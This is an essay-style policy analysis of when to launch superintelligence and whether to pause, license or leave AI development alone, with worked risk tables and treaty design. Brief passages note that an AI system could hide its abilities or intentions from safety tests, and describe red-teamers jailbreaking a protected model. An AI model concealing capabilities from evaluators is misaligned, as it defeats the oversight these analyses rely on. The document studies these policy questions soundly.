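Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, where the disease stands for ageing and every ordinary illness, which a safe superintelligence might cure. He assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if everyone's death rate fell to that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching raises average life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97% (1 − 40/1,400). If superintelligence added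 only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

A third option is to wait while research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's equations imply that the best time to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, r is about 0.105 and the answer is 19%. If it removes half each year, the answer is 3.4%. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong gives the resulting waits:

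| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never launch |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
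| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A high starting risk doesn't by itself justify a long wait. If research halves the risk every year, someone facing a 99% starting risk should wait only a year longer than someone facing 50%. If research is very slow, it's usually better to launch at once, because waiting achieves so little. The longest waits make sense when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow.

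Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, but doesn't claim that this is the right view overall. In the comments on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that even these people want more than long, pleasant lives, since they also want their children to be happy and don't want the world to end. Another critic argued that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations would have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Someone else replied that people can't care very much about distant generations, because they have fewer and fewer children and spend most of their money on the living. Even if that's true, a weak concern for a very large number of future people could justify waiting longer.

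In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his models don't support any particular policy on their own, but his conclusion does favour speed before the final stage, so Haggstrom's reading isn't unfair.

Carlsmith's more technical objection is that Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year is more than three times the real one, which is about 0.75%. Bostrom spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people now alive will die decades from now. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, using the 0.75% rate in Bostrom's formula lowers the launch threshold from a 19% risk to a 6% risk. Someone who puts the starting risk at 10% should then wait almost five years instead of launching now. For long waits, the right death rate lies somewhere between 0.75% and 2.5%, because the death rate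 of people now alive will rise as they age.

### When another year is worth it

Carlsmith prefers a simpler test, which weighs the risks of another year's delay against how much that year would reduce the risk from AI. Each living person has about a 0.75% chance of dying during a year of delay, before superintelligence could help. Humanity also faces other threats to its survival, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, and he puts that risk at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would end both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. The lower figure applies to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future, and the higher one to someone who cares only about people alive today.

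Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year. The first year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, enough to justify a year's pause on either view. The yearly cut drops below 0.75 points after about 9 years, when the risk is 7.5%, and below 0.1 points after about 28 years, when the risk is 1%. Demanding near-certainty of safety would therefore be a mistake even for someone who cared only about the distant future. Binder (2021) was surprised, in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

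Carlsmith thinks a few years of delay would easily pass this test. He criticises advocates who would hold AI back even at a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast that risk is falling. Gan's simulations also support a fairly long pause. In the more hopeful case, where the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's AI, extending a joint pause from two years to three cuts the chance of catastrophe from about 7% to about 2%. That fall of more than four points is well above Carlsmith's threshold, though it depends on inputs Gan invented.

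Other models give less encouraging results for long pauses. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of each new step in AI from the danger of living with the AI that already exists. A pause postpones the steps but prolongs exposure to existing systems. If research reduces danger at a rate of m a month, a pause of δ months has the value of only

(1 − e^(−mδ)) / m

months at the initial rate. With m at 5%, six months of pause are worth 5.2, two years are worth 14 months, and five years are worth 19. If research achieves nothing, the pause only adds exposure.

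Bostrom's and Carlsmith's figures assume an ideal pause that everyone obeys and that ends at the right time. The next table drops these assumptions, using the same 20% starting risk and an intended pause of five years. In the leakage rows, a secret or foreign project has a 25% chance of finishing first, with an AI that carries a 40% risk. In the late rows, the pause lasts 15 years, but researchers run out of useful work after five. All figures are percentage points.

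| Pause | Cut in AI risk | Net gain for people alive today | Net gain for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 8.2 | +4.4 | +7.7 |
| With leakage | 1.1 | −2.6 | +0.6 |
| Ends ten years late | 8.2 | −3.1 | +6.7 |
| With leakage and a late end | 1.1 | −10.1 | −0.4 |

Leakage removes about seven points of benefit on either view. Ending the pause late reduces the benefit to people alive today by about as much, but reduces the benefit to humanity's survival by only one point. So someone who cares mainly about future generations should worry far more about cheating than about delay, as long as the pause does end. The probabilities are invented but not extreme, and they are enough to turn a good pause into a bad one for people alive today.

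### What builds up during a pause

During a halt to training, factories can keep making chips for existing models, and researchers can keep finding better methods. When the halt ends, developers can use all these chips and methods at once, a problem known as overhang. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* warns that capabilities could then jump almost overnight, and that a longer pause would make the jump larger. People would also have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

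Suppose that the world's compute normally grows 2.6-fold a year and that methods improve tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates. Together they increase the effective size of a training run 26-fold each year. Suppose also that a three-year pause slows improvement in methods to a third of its usual speed but doesn't slow the growth of compute. By the end, developers have about 18 times the compute and methods 10 times as good, so they can increase the effective size of a training run roughly 176-fold. That equals about 19 months of normal progress, so by this rough calculation a 36-month pause would delay AI by only about 17 months.

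Supporters of a pause reply that it would also discourage investment. Companies buy many of their chips to train better models, and would order fewer if the law forbade that training. If compute grew only 1.3-fold a year, the jump would shrink to about 22-fold, or 11 months of normal progress. A moratorium on new data centres would have a similar effect on chips, though methods would still improve.

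Anton Leicht doubts that the AI industry's finances would survive a pause. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* argues that the point of a pause is to buy time to improve the present circumstances. In reply, Leicht describes a pause as something like a new and biased draw of the circumstances in which people build advanced AI. He accepts that he hasn't fully developed this argument. But a collapse in investment would greatly reduce the overhang, so opponents of a pause can worry about either the collapse or the overhang, but shouldn't count the full harm of both.

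The danger also depends on how the pause ends. A government could raise the permitted size of training runs in small steps and check the results of each step before allowing the next. Developers would still have the extra chips, but they couldn't use them all as soon as the pause ended.

### Who decides to start again

Carlsmith distinguishes stopping work, which he calls red-lighting, from approving its resumption, or green-lighting. A halt can begin with one simple rule, such as a limit on compute, but a restart requires someone to judge whether a particular project is safe enough and to be able to approve it. Carlsmith expects countries to be less willing to join a scheme that has no serious plan for approving restarts. He would adjust the safety standard to the circumstances. For example, if secret projects were catching up, it might make sense to let careful developers proceed at a risk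 that would otherwise be too high.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke judges possible exit conditions by four criteria: whether they track the real danger, whether everyone can tell when they have been met, how much freedom they leave each country, and whether similar treaties have used them. No condition does well on all four. It also matters who could abuse each one.

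| What ends the pause | Who could prolong it | Who could end it too soon |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Nobody, unless the members agree to extend it | Any member whose consent an extension needs |
| A capability or safety test | Whoever writes or runs the test | Developers who train models to pass it |
| A scientific consensus | A minority of experts, or whoever appoints them | Governments that replace cautious experts |
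| A political vote | A president with a veto, or one of the treaty powers | A majority that the industry has won over |

A fixed end date is easy to check and has many precedents, but reaching it is not evidence that AI is safe. Developers who expect a pause to end can also prepare for that day by stockpiling chips.

A test tracks the danger more closely if it is a good one. Finke describes a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none of them succeeded on all ten test cases. When anyone could take part, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Bostrom's model has a related problem. An AI system with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe passes each test 80% of the time, and one with a 10% chance passes 90% of the time. If nothing changed between tests, the first system would pass five in a row about 33% of the time,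 and the second 59% of the time. Five such tests would almost always catch a system with an 80% risk, but they couldn't settle whether a moderately dangerous one was ready.

A council of experts deciding when to end a pause could weigh evidence that no single test covers. Finke rates this kind of condition highest for accuracy but finds little precedent for it. Governments would have to decide who sat on the council and what question to ask it. If the question was whether anyone had proved superintelligence safe, the answer might be no for a very long time. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that developers probably could not meet a standard of proof within decades, because an AI could hide its intentions. Lifland also thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Carlsmith's arithmetic implies that a council should instead ask whether another year would reduce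 the risk enough to justify the wait.

A vote lets the public decide how much risk to accept, which isn't a purely scientific question. People have good reasons to differ on it, since someone who is old or ill has more to lose from delay than a healthy 30-year-old. But the result depends heavily on what happens if nobody can agree. If Congress passed a pause with no end date, a president who liked it could veto its repeal, and opponents would need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto. If the pause expired after two years, a president who disliked it could veto its renewal.

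Treaties have the same problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty without an exit clause generally ends only when every member consents, so a single member can keep it in force. Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new body would propose conditions for easing the limits. If the members couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave early with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centres have taken about that long to build.

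This plan protects well against a pause that never ends. But a country that wanted to resume could refuse both the conditions and the extension, so the least cautious member would decide whether the pause continued. Japan used its right to end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited warships since 1922, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Members can also make a fixed-term treaty permanent, as they did in 1995 with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which began in 1970 with a term of 25 years.

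### Collapse and stagnation

The economist Robert Higgs's *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) is the classic account of why emergency powers last. Governments expand during wars and depressions, and afterwards they give up only some of their new powers. Officials and the businesses that benefit want to keep the powers, and the public gets used to them. In 1933, for example, President Roosevelt closed the country's banks under a law Congress had passed in 1917 for use against wartime enemies.

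An expiry date would not guarantee that a pause ended. An American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, but presidents have renewed the one declared over Iran in 1979 every year for more than four decades. Congress set parts of the Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005 but kept extending them, and the act's power to collect business records did not lapse until 2020. A pause could also be extended repeatedly if the people who ran it could renew it, and the companies it protected from competition might support renewal.

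Higgs's ratchet isn't inevitable. The United States abolished most of its wartime rationing and price controls soon after 1945, partly because voters could see that the war was over. An AI pause might have no such clear endpoint. Bostrom suggests that people might postpone a launch repeatedly, like a swimmer who keeps deciding to get into the cold water a minute later. If the people in charge were always fairly young and healthy, each new group might also have good reasons to wait.

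He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, unless one developer or a single international body controlled the timing. A strict worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because no rival outside it can force it to end by catching up. So the features that stop a pause from collapsing also make it harder to end. Carlsmith thinks never building superintelligence would be a serious mistake, but he doesn't expect any ban to be strict enough to last that long.

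The ideal five-year pause in the earlier table raises the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe from 80% to 88%. If a world without superintelligence were worthless, the pause would still be worth trying as long as its chance of becoming permanent was below about 9%. If such a world were worth half as much as one with safe superintelligence, the limit would be about 21%. Most people don't consider their present lives worthless, so they should accept a larger risk of stagnation than Bostrom's surgery comparison might suggest. Stagnation might also be reversible, because a later government could lift the ban, whereas deaths caused by AI would be permanent. People who died before the ban was lifted wouldn't benefit, though.

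A pause of a few years between rivals is more likely to collapse than to cause stagnation, because the incentive to cheat may grow quickly. Stagnation becomes a serious danger only if the controls can last for decades. A short pause that expires unless legislators renew it would limit that danger, but if nothing replaced it, developers would resume the race with more chips than before. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, licensing would replace the pause, so officials could approve one cautious step at a time without first having to certify that superintelligence was safe.

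## A worked comparison of the three regimes

Nobody knows how likely a pause is to hold or a licensing office is to resist capture, but invented figures can show how much these probabilities matter. Suppose the chance of an irreversible AI catastrophe is 20% under laissez-faire. Licensing cuts it to 12% if it works, but leaves it at 20% if the industry captures the licensing office. A pause cuts it to 8% if it holds. If it leaks, less careful developers take the lead and the risk rises to 26%. The pause lasts five years, and the delay adds one percentage point of risk from other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, that safe advanced AI might have prevented.

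| Regime | Works as designed | Fails | 50% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Licensing | 12% | 20% | 16% |
| Pause | 9% | 27% | 18% |

The pause is clearly the safest regime if it works as intended. If each intervention is as likely to fail as to work, licensing is safer than the pause, and both are still safer than laissez-faire.

Let h be the chance that the pause holds and c the chance that the industry captures the licensing office. In percentage points, the risks are

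pause: 27 − 18h
licensing: 12 + 8c

The pause beats laissez-faire if h, its chance of holding, is above 7/18, or about 39%. It beats licensing with a 50% chance of capture if h is above 11/18, or about 61%. If h is 50%, licensing beats the pause only if the chance of capture is below 75%. Even licensing with no chance of capture would lose to the pause if h were above about 83%.

These inputs favor licensing in one respect, because they make a captured office no worse than no office. A captured office might be worse if it reassured the public about dangerous models or kept out a more careful competitor. If capture raised the risk to 24%, licensing with a 50% chance of capture would carry an 18% risk, the same as the pause.

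### What else moves the ranking

People disagree most about the risk under laissez-faire, so the next table varies that figure and keeps the proportions the same. Licensing removes 40% of the risk if it works, while a pause removes 60% if it holds and adds 30% if it leaks. The extra point of other risk stays fixed.

| Risk under laissez-faire | Licensing, 50% chance of capture | Pause, 50% chance of leaking | How likely the pause must be to hold to beat laissez-faire | To beat licensing |
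|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.6% | 2.7% | 89% | It can't |
| 5% | 4% | 5.3% | 56% | 78% |
| 20% | 16% | 18% | 39% | 61% |
| 50% | 40% | 44% | 36% | 58% |
| 75% | 60% | 65% | 35% | 57% |

If the risk is small, a pause is hard to justify because the harm from delay outweighs the added safety. Once the risk exceeds about 20%, the thresholds barely change. Someone who thinks the risk is 75% has much more reason to want something done than someone who thinks it is 20%, but hardly more reason to prefer a pause to licensing. That choice depends mainly on whether the pause would hold.

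The figures so far leave out the benefits that people would lose by waiting. About 0.75% of people die each year. If safe advanced AI would have saved all of them, a five-year pause is as bad for people alive today as another 3.75 points of catastrophe risk. If licensing delays AI by one year, that adds 0.75 points. The pause and licensing now both total 12.75 points if they work as designed. If each has a 50% chance of failing, licensing comes to 16.75 and the pause to 21.75, which is worse than laissez-faire. The pause would need a 60% chance of holding to beat laissez-faire, and a 78% chance to beat licensing that has a 50% chance of failing.

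That is close to the largest loss of life that delay could cause. If AI prevented only 5% of deaths, the loss from a five-year delay would be about 0.2 points and the original ranking would stand. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can nearly ignore this loss too.

Customers would also go without better AI services. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* estimates this loss in a scenario where a company first puts all its compute into safety research and only then builds more capable models. By then it has more chips, so it can develop at the original speed with a smaller share of them and use the rest for safety. In one version, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services. But they lose all of the value from the first two years, which would make the policy hard to defend at an election.

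### Mixtures and sequences

A government can also combine these regimes or move from one to another. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with the crudest rule and replacing it as officials learn to run something better:

- Companies use all their compute to serve customers, which amounts to a pause.
- Research then resumes under one of two limits. Companies might have to spend at least 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on safety research that they publish. Or they might be allowed to use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research.
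- Finally, independent assessors estimate the risk that each company is running, and the government caps it at, for example, 1% a month.

The last stage is close to licensing. In the project's illustrative figures, it reduces the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%, a slightly larger proportional cut than licensing achieves in the example above. The project's members disagree about whether to slow development sharply today. They are confident that a sharp slowdown would be right once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, and they all want to try a moderate slowdown now.

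Another approach is to license models now and pause only if evidence shows that the danger is high. To evaluate this, suppose the 20% risk of catastrophe under laissez-faire is an average of two possibilities. There is a 25% chance that advanced AI is very dangerous and the risk is 65%, and a 75% chance that the risk is only 5%.

Suppose a warning reveals that AI is very dangerous. If a pause still has only a 50% chance of holding, it carries a 56% risk, compared with 52% for licensing, so the government should keep licensing despite the warning. But suppose officials have already tracked the chips and trained inspectors, and the warning also frightens rivals, so that the pause has an 80% chance of holding. Its risk is then about 39%, and switching to it makes sense.

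| Policy | Overall risk |
|---|---|
| Laissez-faire | 20% |
| Pause now | 18% |
| Licensing, with or without a warning, but no preparation for a pause | 16% |
| Licensing with a prepared pause, if a very dangerous AI gives a timely warning half the time | 14.3% |
| The same, with pacing that raises the chance of a timely warning to 80% | 13.3% |

Pacing helps here because it gives people more time to notice a warning. The last row leaves out any lead that pacing gives foreign rivals, and that lead could easily outweigh the one-point gain from pacing.

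Nearly all the benefit of the prepared pause comes from cases where the industry has captured the licensing office. If AI is very dangerous, licensing brings the risk down to 39% when the office works, the same as the pause, but the risk is 65% when the industry has captured the office. A captured office is unlikely to order a pause, so Congress should give that power to somebody else.

Someone also has to decide what counts as a warning. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose an "if-then" version of pacing. The government would set thresholds in advance for which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into safety research or into spreading the AI that already exists. Fist and colleagues hope that people who disagree about how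 fast AI will improve could still agree on thresholds, since those who expect slow progress would expect nobody to cross them.

Existing thresholds aren't good enough for this. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that companies' capability thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company has crossed one. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any way to measure them. A company can also withdraw a voluntary trigger. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urges Anthropic to restore the commitment to pause that it dropped in February.

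So a public body would have to set the trigger, but perhaps not alone. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. Even a well-chosen trigger would miss an AI system that hid its abilities, so expecting a timely warning half the time may be optimistic.

The order of the steps also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises one proposed federal framework for listing duties that must be carried out in order without stating their prerequisites. A law that requires audits, for instance, does little until there are competent auditors.

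### Building enforcement before deciding to use it

The prepared pause in the table is worth having even though the government will probably never use it. Economists call this option value. For example, a company that buys the right to drill for oil next year can wait to see the oil price before deciding whether to drill.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies the idea to companies adopting AI, cautions that a series of decisions isn't always a real option. The holder needs a credible right to act later, a limit on what it can lose, and a later decision that still matters. A power to pause could fail any of these conditions: judges might strike it down when a president first used it, it might do great harm in the wrong hands, or officials might use it only after somebody had trained and copied a dangerous model. Barnett warns that by then no inspector could confirm that every copy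 was gone.

In the example, preparing for a pause lowers the overall risk by about 1.7 points, from 16% to 14.3%. This benefit has to be weighed against the danger that the power will be misused. If misuse would be a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe, preparation is worthwhile unless misuse is more than about 17% likely. If it would be half as bad, because a president used the power to entrench himself, that threshold falls to about 3%. People who distrust their government and people who fear AI could accept all the other figures and still disagree about the danger of misuse.

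The risk of misuse depends partly on how Congress designs the power. A uniform limit on compute leaves officials little room for favouritism, but the AI Futures Project concedes that its preferred system of risk assessments is easier to abuse, because nobody can prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, publishing what they do, and making their powers expire. He also points out that an agency can approve or halt AI development without controlling any AI itself, just as the FAA certifies aircraft without building them. But a power with an expiry date might lapse just before the government needs it.

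Fist and colleagues would judge preparations by five tests. A measure should:

- target only work that could do serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or be useful anyway, if the danger turns out to be small;
- avoid putting careful companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating an agency that somebody is likely to misuse.

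One measure they think passes these tests is a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office. That is less than a tenth of the cost of the billion-dollar training run in the earlier examples. It would pay for people who understand frontier models, and the government would need them for licensing, a pause, or dealing with an accident. Surveillance of individual researchers would be much harder to justify, because it is open to abuse and has little other use.

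### Can anyone know what is feasible?

People can change the 50% chance that a pause holds. Carlsmith thinks political will could shift dramatically as AI starts to transform people's lives. He cites the Second World War, in which the Allies mobilised 60–80 million personnel and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox published, Kokotajlo uses the same war to show how quickly relations between countries can change. The United States and the Soviet Union had been almost enemies, but within a few years their officials were constantly discussing strategy and supplies, although the Soviets were still spying on the American atomic bomb project.

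A pause can also become less feasible. Barnett expects this to happen as economies come to depend on better AI and AI companies gain political influence. The public could demand a halt after an accident or oppose one after a medical breakthrough.

The comparison should include the effect of efforts to improve each regime. If campaigners raised the chance of the pause holding from 50% to 65%, its risk would fall to 15.3%, below licensing's 16%. But if other campaigners reduced the chance of capture from 50% to 40%, licensing's risk would fall to 15.2%, slightly below the pause's again. Each percentage point added to the pause's chance of holding cuts its risk by 0.18 points, while each point taken off the chance of capture cuts licensing's risk by only 0.08. Effort is therefore better spent on improving the pause, unless each point is more than about twice as hard to gain there.

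*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with strong international cooperation and ten years of safety work, and at 75% if almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Greenblatt nevertheless recommends concentrating on plans in which a leading company, or a small team inside one, does what it can with little political support. Effort spent on an unlikely agreement is lost if the agreement never comes, so the best outcome isn't always the best one to work towards. Preparations that would help under several regimes avoid much of this loss.

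People can also use "realistic" to justify whatever already exists. The economist Ronald Coase, whom Cole quotes, thought the usual question was whether to restructure an agency or amend a provision in a statute. Someone who asks only that kind of question will never consider a treaty between the United States and China. Views of what is realistic also change quickly. Amodei changed his view of how realistic a slowdown was within eight months.

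But Coase also wrote that "we are choosing between social arrangements which are all more or less failures", and that includes the existing arrangement. The table leaves out the chance that laissez-faire fails because a government abandons it. The American government had already done so in the summer of 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an accident under laissez-faire leads a frightened government to impose a badly planned pause that leaks. The risk under laissez-faire is then 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 27, or about 22%, and a planned pause needs only a 27% chance of holding to be less risky.

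### When a step in the right direction does harm

Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956) that if an economy can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others may make things worse. For example, a monopolist whose factory pollutes a river keeps its price high and its output low, so it pollutes less than competing firms would. If the government breaks up the monopoly and does nothing about the pollution, the river gets dirtier, and the harm could be greater than the benefit of lower prices.

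AI policy has the same structure. A worldwide pause may be best, but a partial pause can be worse than none, which is why the leaky pause in the example carries a higher risk than laissez-faire. Similarly, in Gan's simulations, a monthly limit on risk makes the leading country's AI safer but the world more dangerous.

Lipsey and Lancaster showed that a partial reform may do harm, but this gives opponents of regulation little support, because removing a rule is also a partial reform. If Congress overrode state AI laws because competition usually works well, while courts still couldn't make companies pay for a catastrophe, it would make the same mistake as the government that broke up the monopoly. The remedy is to compare whole arrangements, including rivals, courts and existing laws. That takes more work than asking whether a policy moves towards the ideal, and the analyst may still miss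 an important interaction.

### Averages and worst cases

A single probability can also hide disagreement. Suppose three advisers put the risk under laissez-faire at 5% and a fourth puts it at 65%, for an average of 20%. All four think that a pause has a 70% chance of holding and that capture is 50% likely. Using the average, the pause is better, with a risk of 14.4% against 16% for licensing. But on their own estimates, the three advisers who chose 5% would each prefer licensing, with a risk of 4% against 4.35% for the pause. The average favors the pause because the fourth adviser sees a much larger difference, with a risk of 45% for the pause against 52% for licensing.

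The fourth adviser's fears may deserve this much weight, since the stakes are much higher if that adviser is correct. But a minister who sees only "20%" won't know that three of the four advisers would have chosen the other policy. The advisers may also be estimating different things. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)*, a compilation of published estimates, warns that the estimates differ in their definitions of doom, the periods they cover, and the conditions attached to them.

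Thresholds are more useful than averages because people who can't agree on the chance that a pause would hold may still agree on whether it is above or below 61%. If they can't, they at least know what to investigate, such as how many chips inspectors would miss. Anyone who prefers licensing to a pause is already assuming something about how often each would fail, even if they refuse to give numbers.

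Some people would reject averages here because humanity can't recover from extinction. On this view, perhaps governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, this rule ranks the pause last, because its worst case is a 27% risk, compared with 20% for each of the others. The rule would favour a pause only if a leaky pause were safer than laissez-faire, which here means that the AI risk under a leaky pause would have to be below 19%.

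Another cautious rule favours pacing. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company that learns about a technology both by expanding it and by waiting. Expansion can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits. They prove that an adaptive speed limit, which caps how fast the company may expand and changes as evidence arrives, gives society the best guaranteed result. The guarantee holds whatever the company privately learns, and even if it cares too little about harm to others. Going slowly now also keeps open the option of halting later. The model has only one company, which obeys the limit, so the result supports pacing where a government can enforce the limit but doesn't cover a foreign rival that ignores it.

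*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines when a regulator can promise both a cap on monthly risk and a delay of no more than 12 months. In its scenario, a regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as the scenario assumes. Nobody has measured that productivity, so a regulator who chose a guarantee over averages would still have to guess whether the guarantee was possible.
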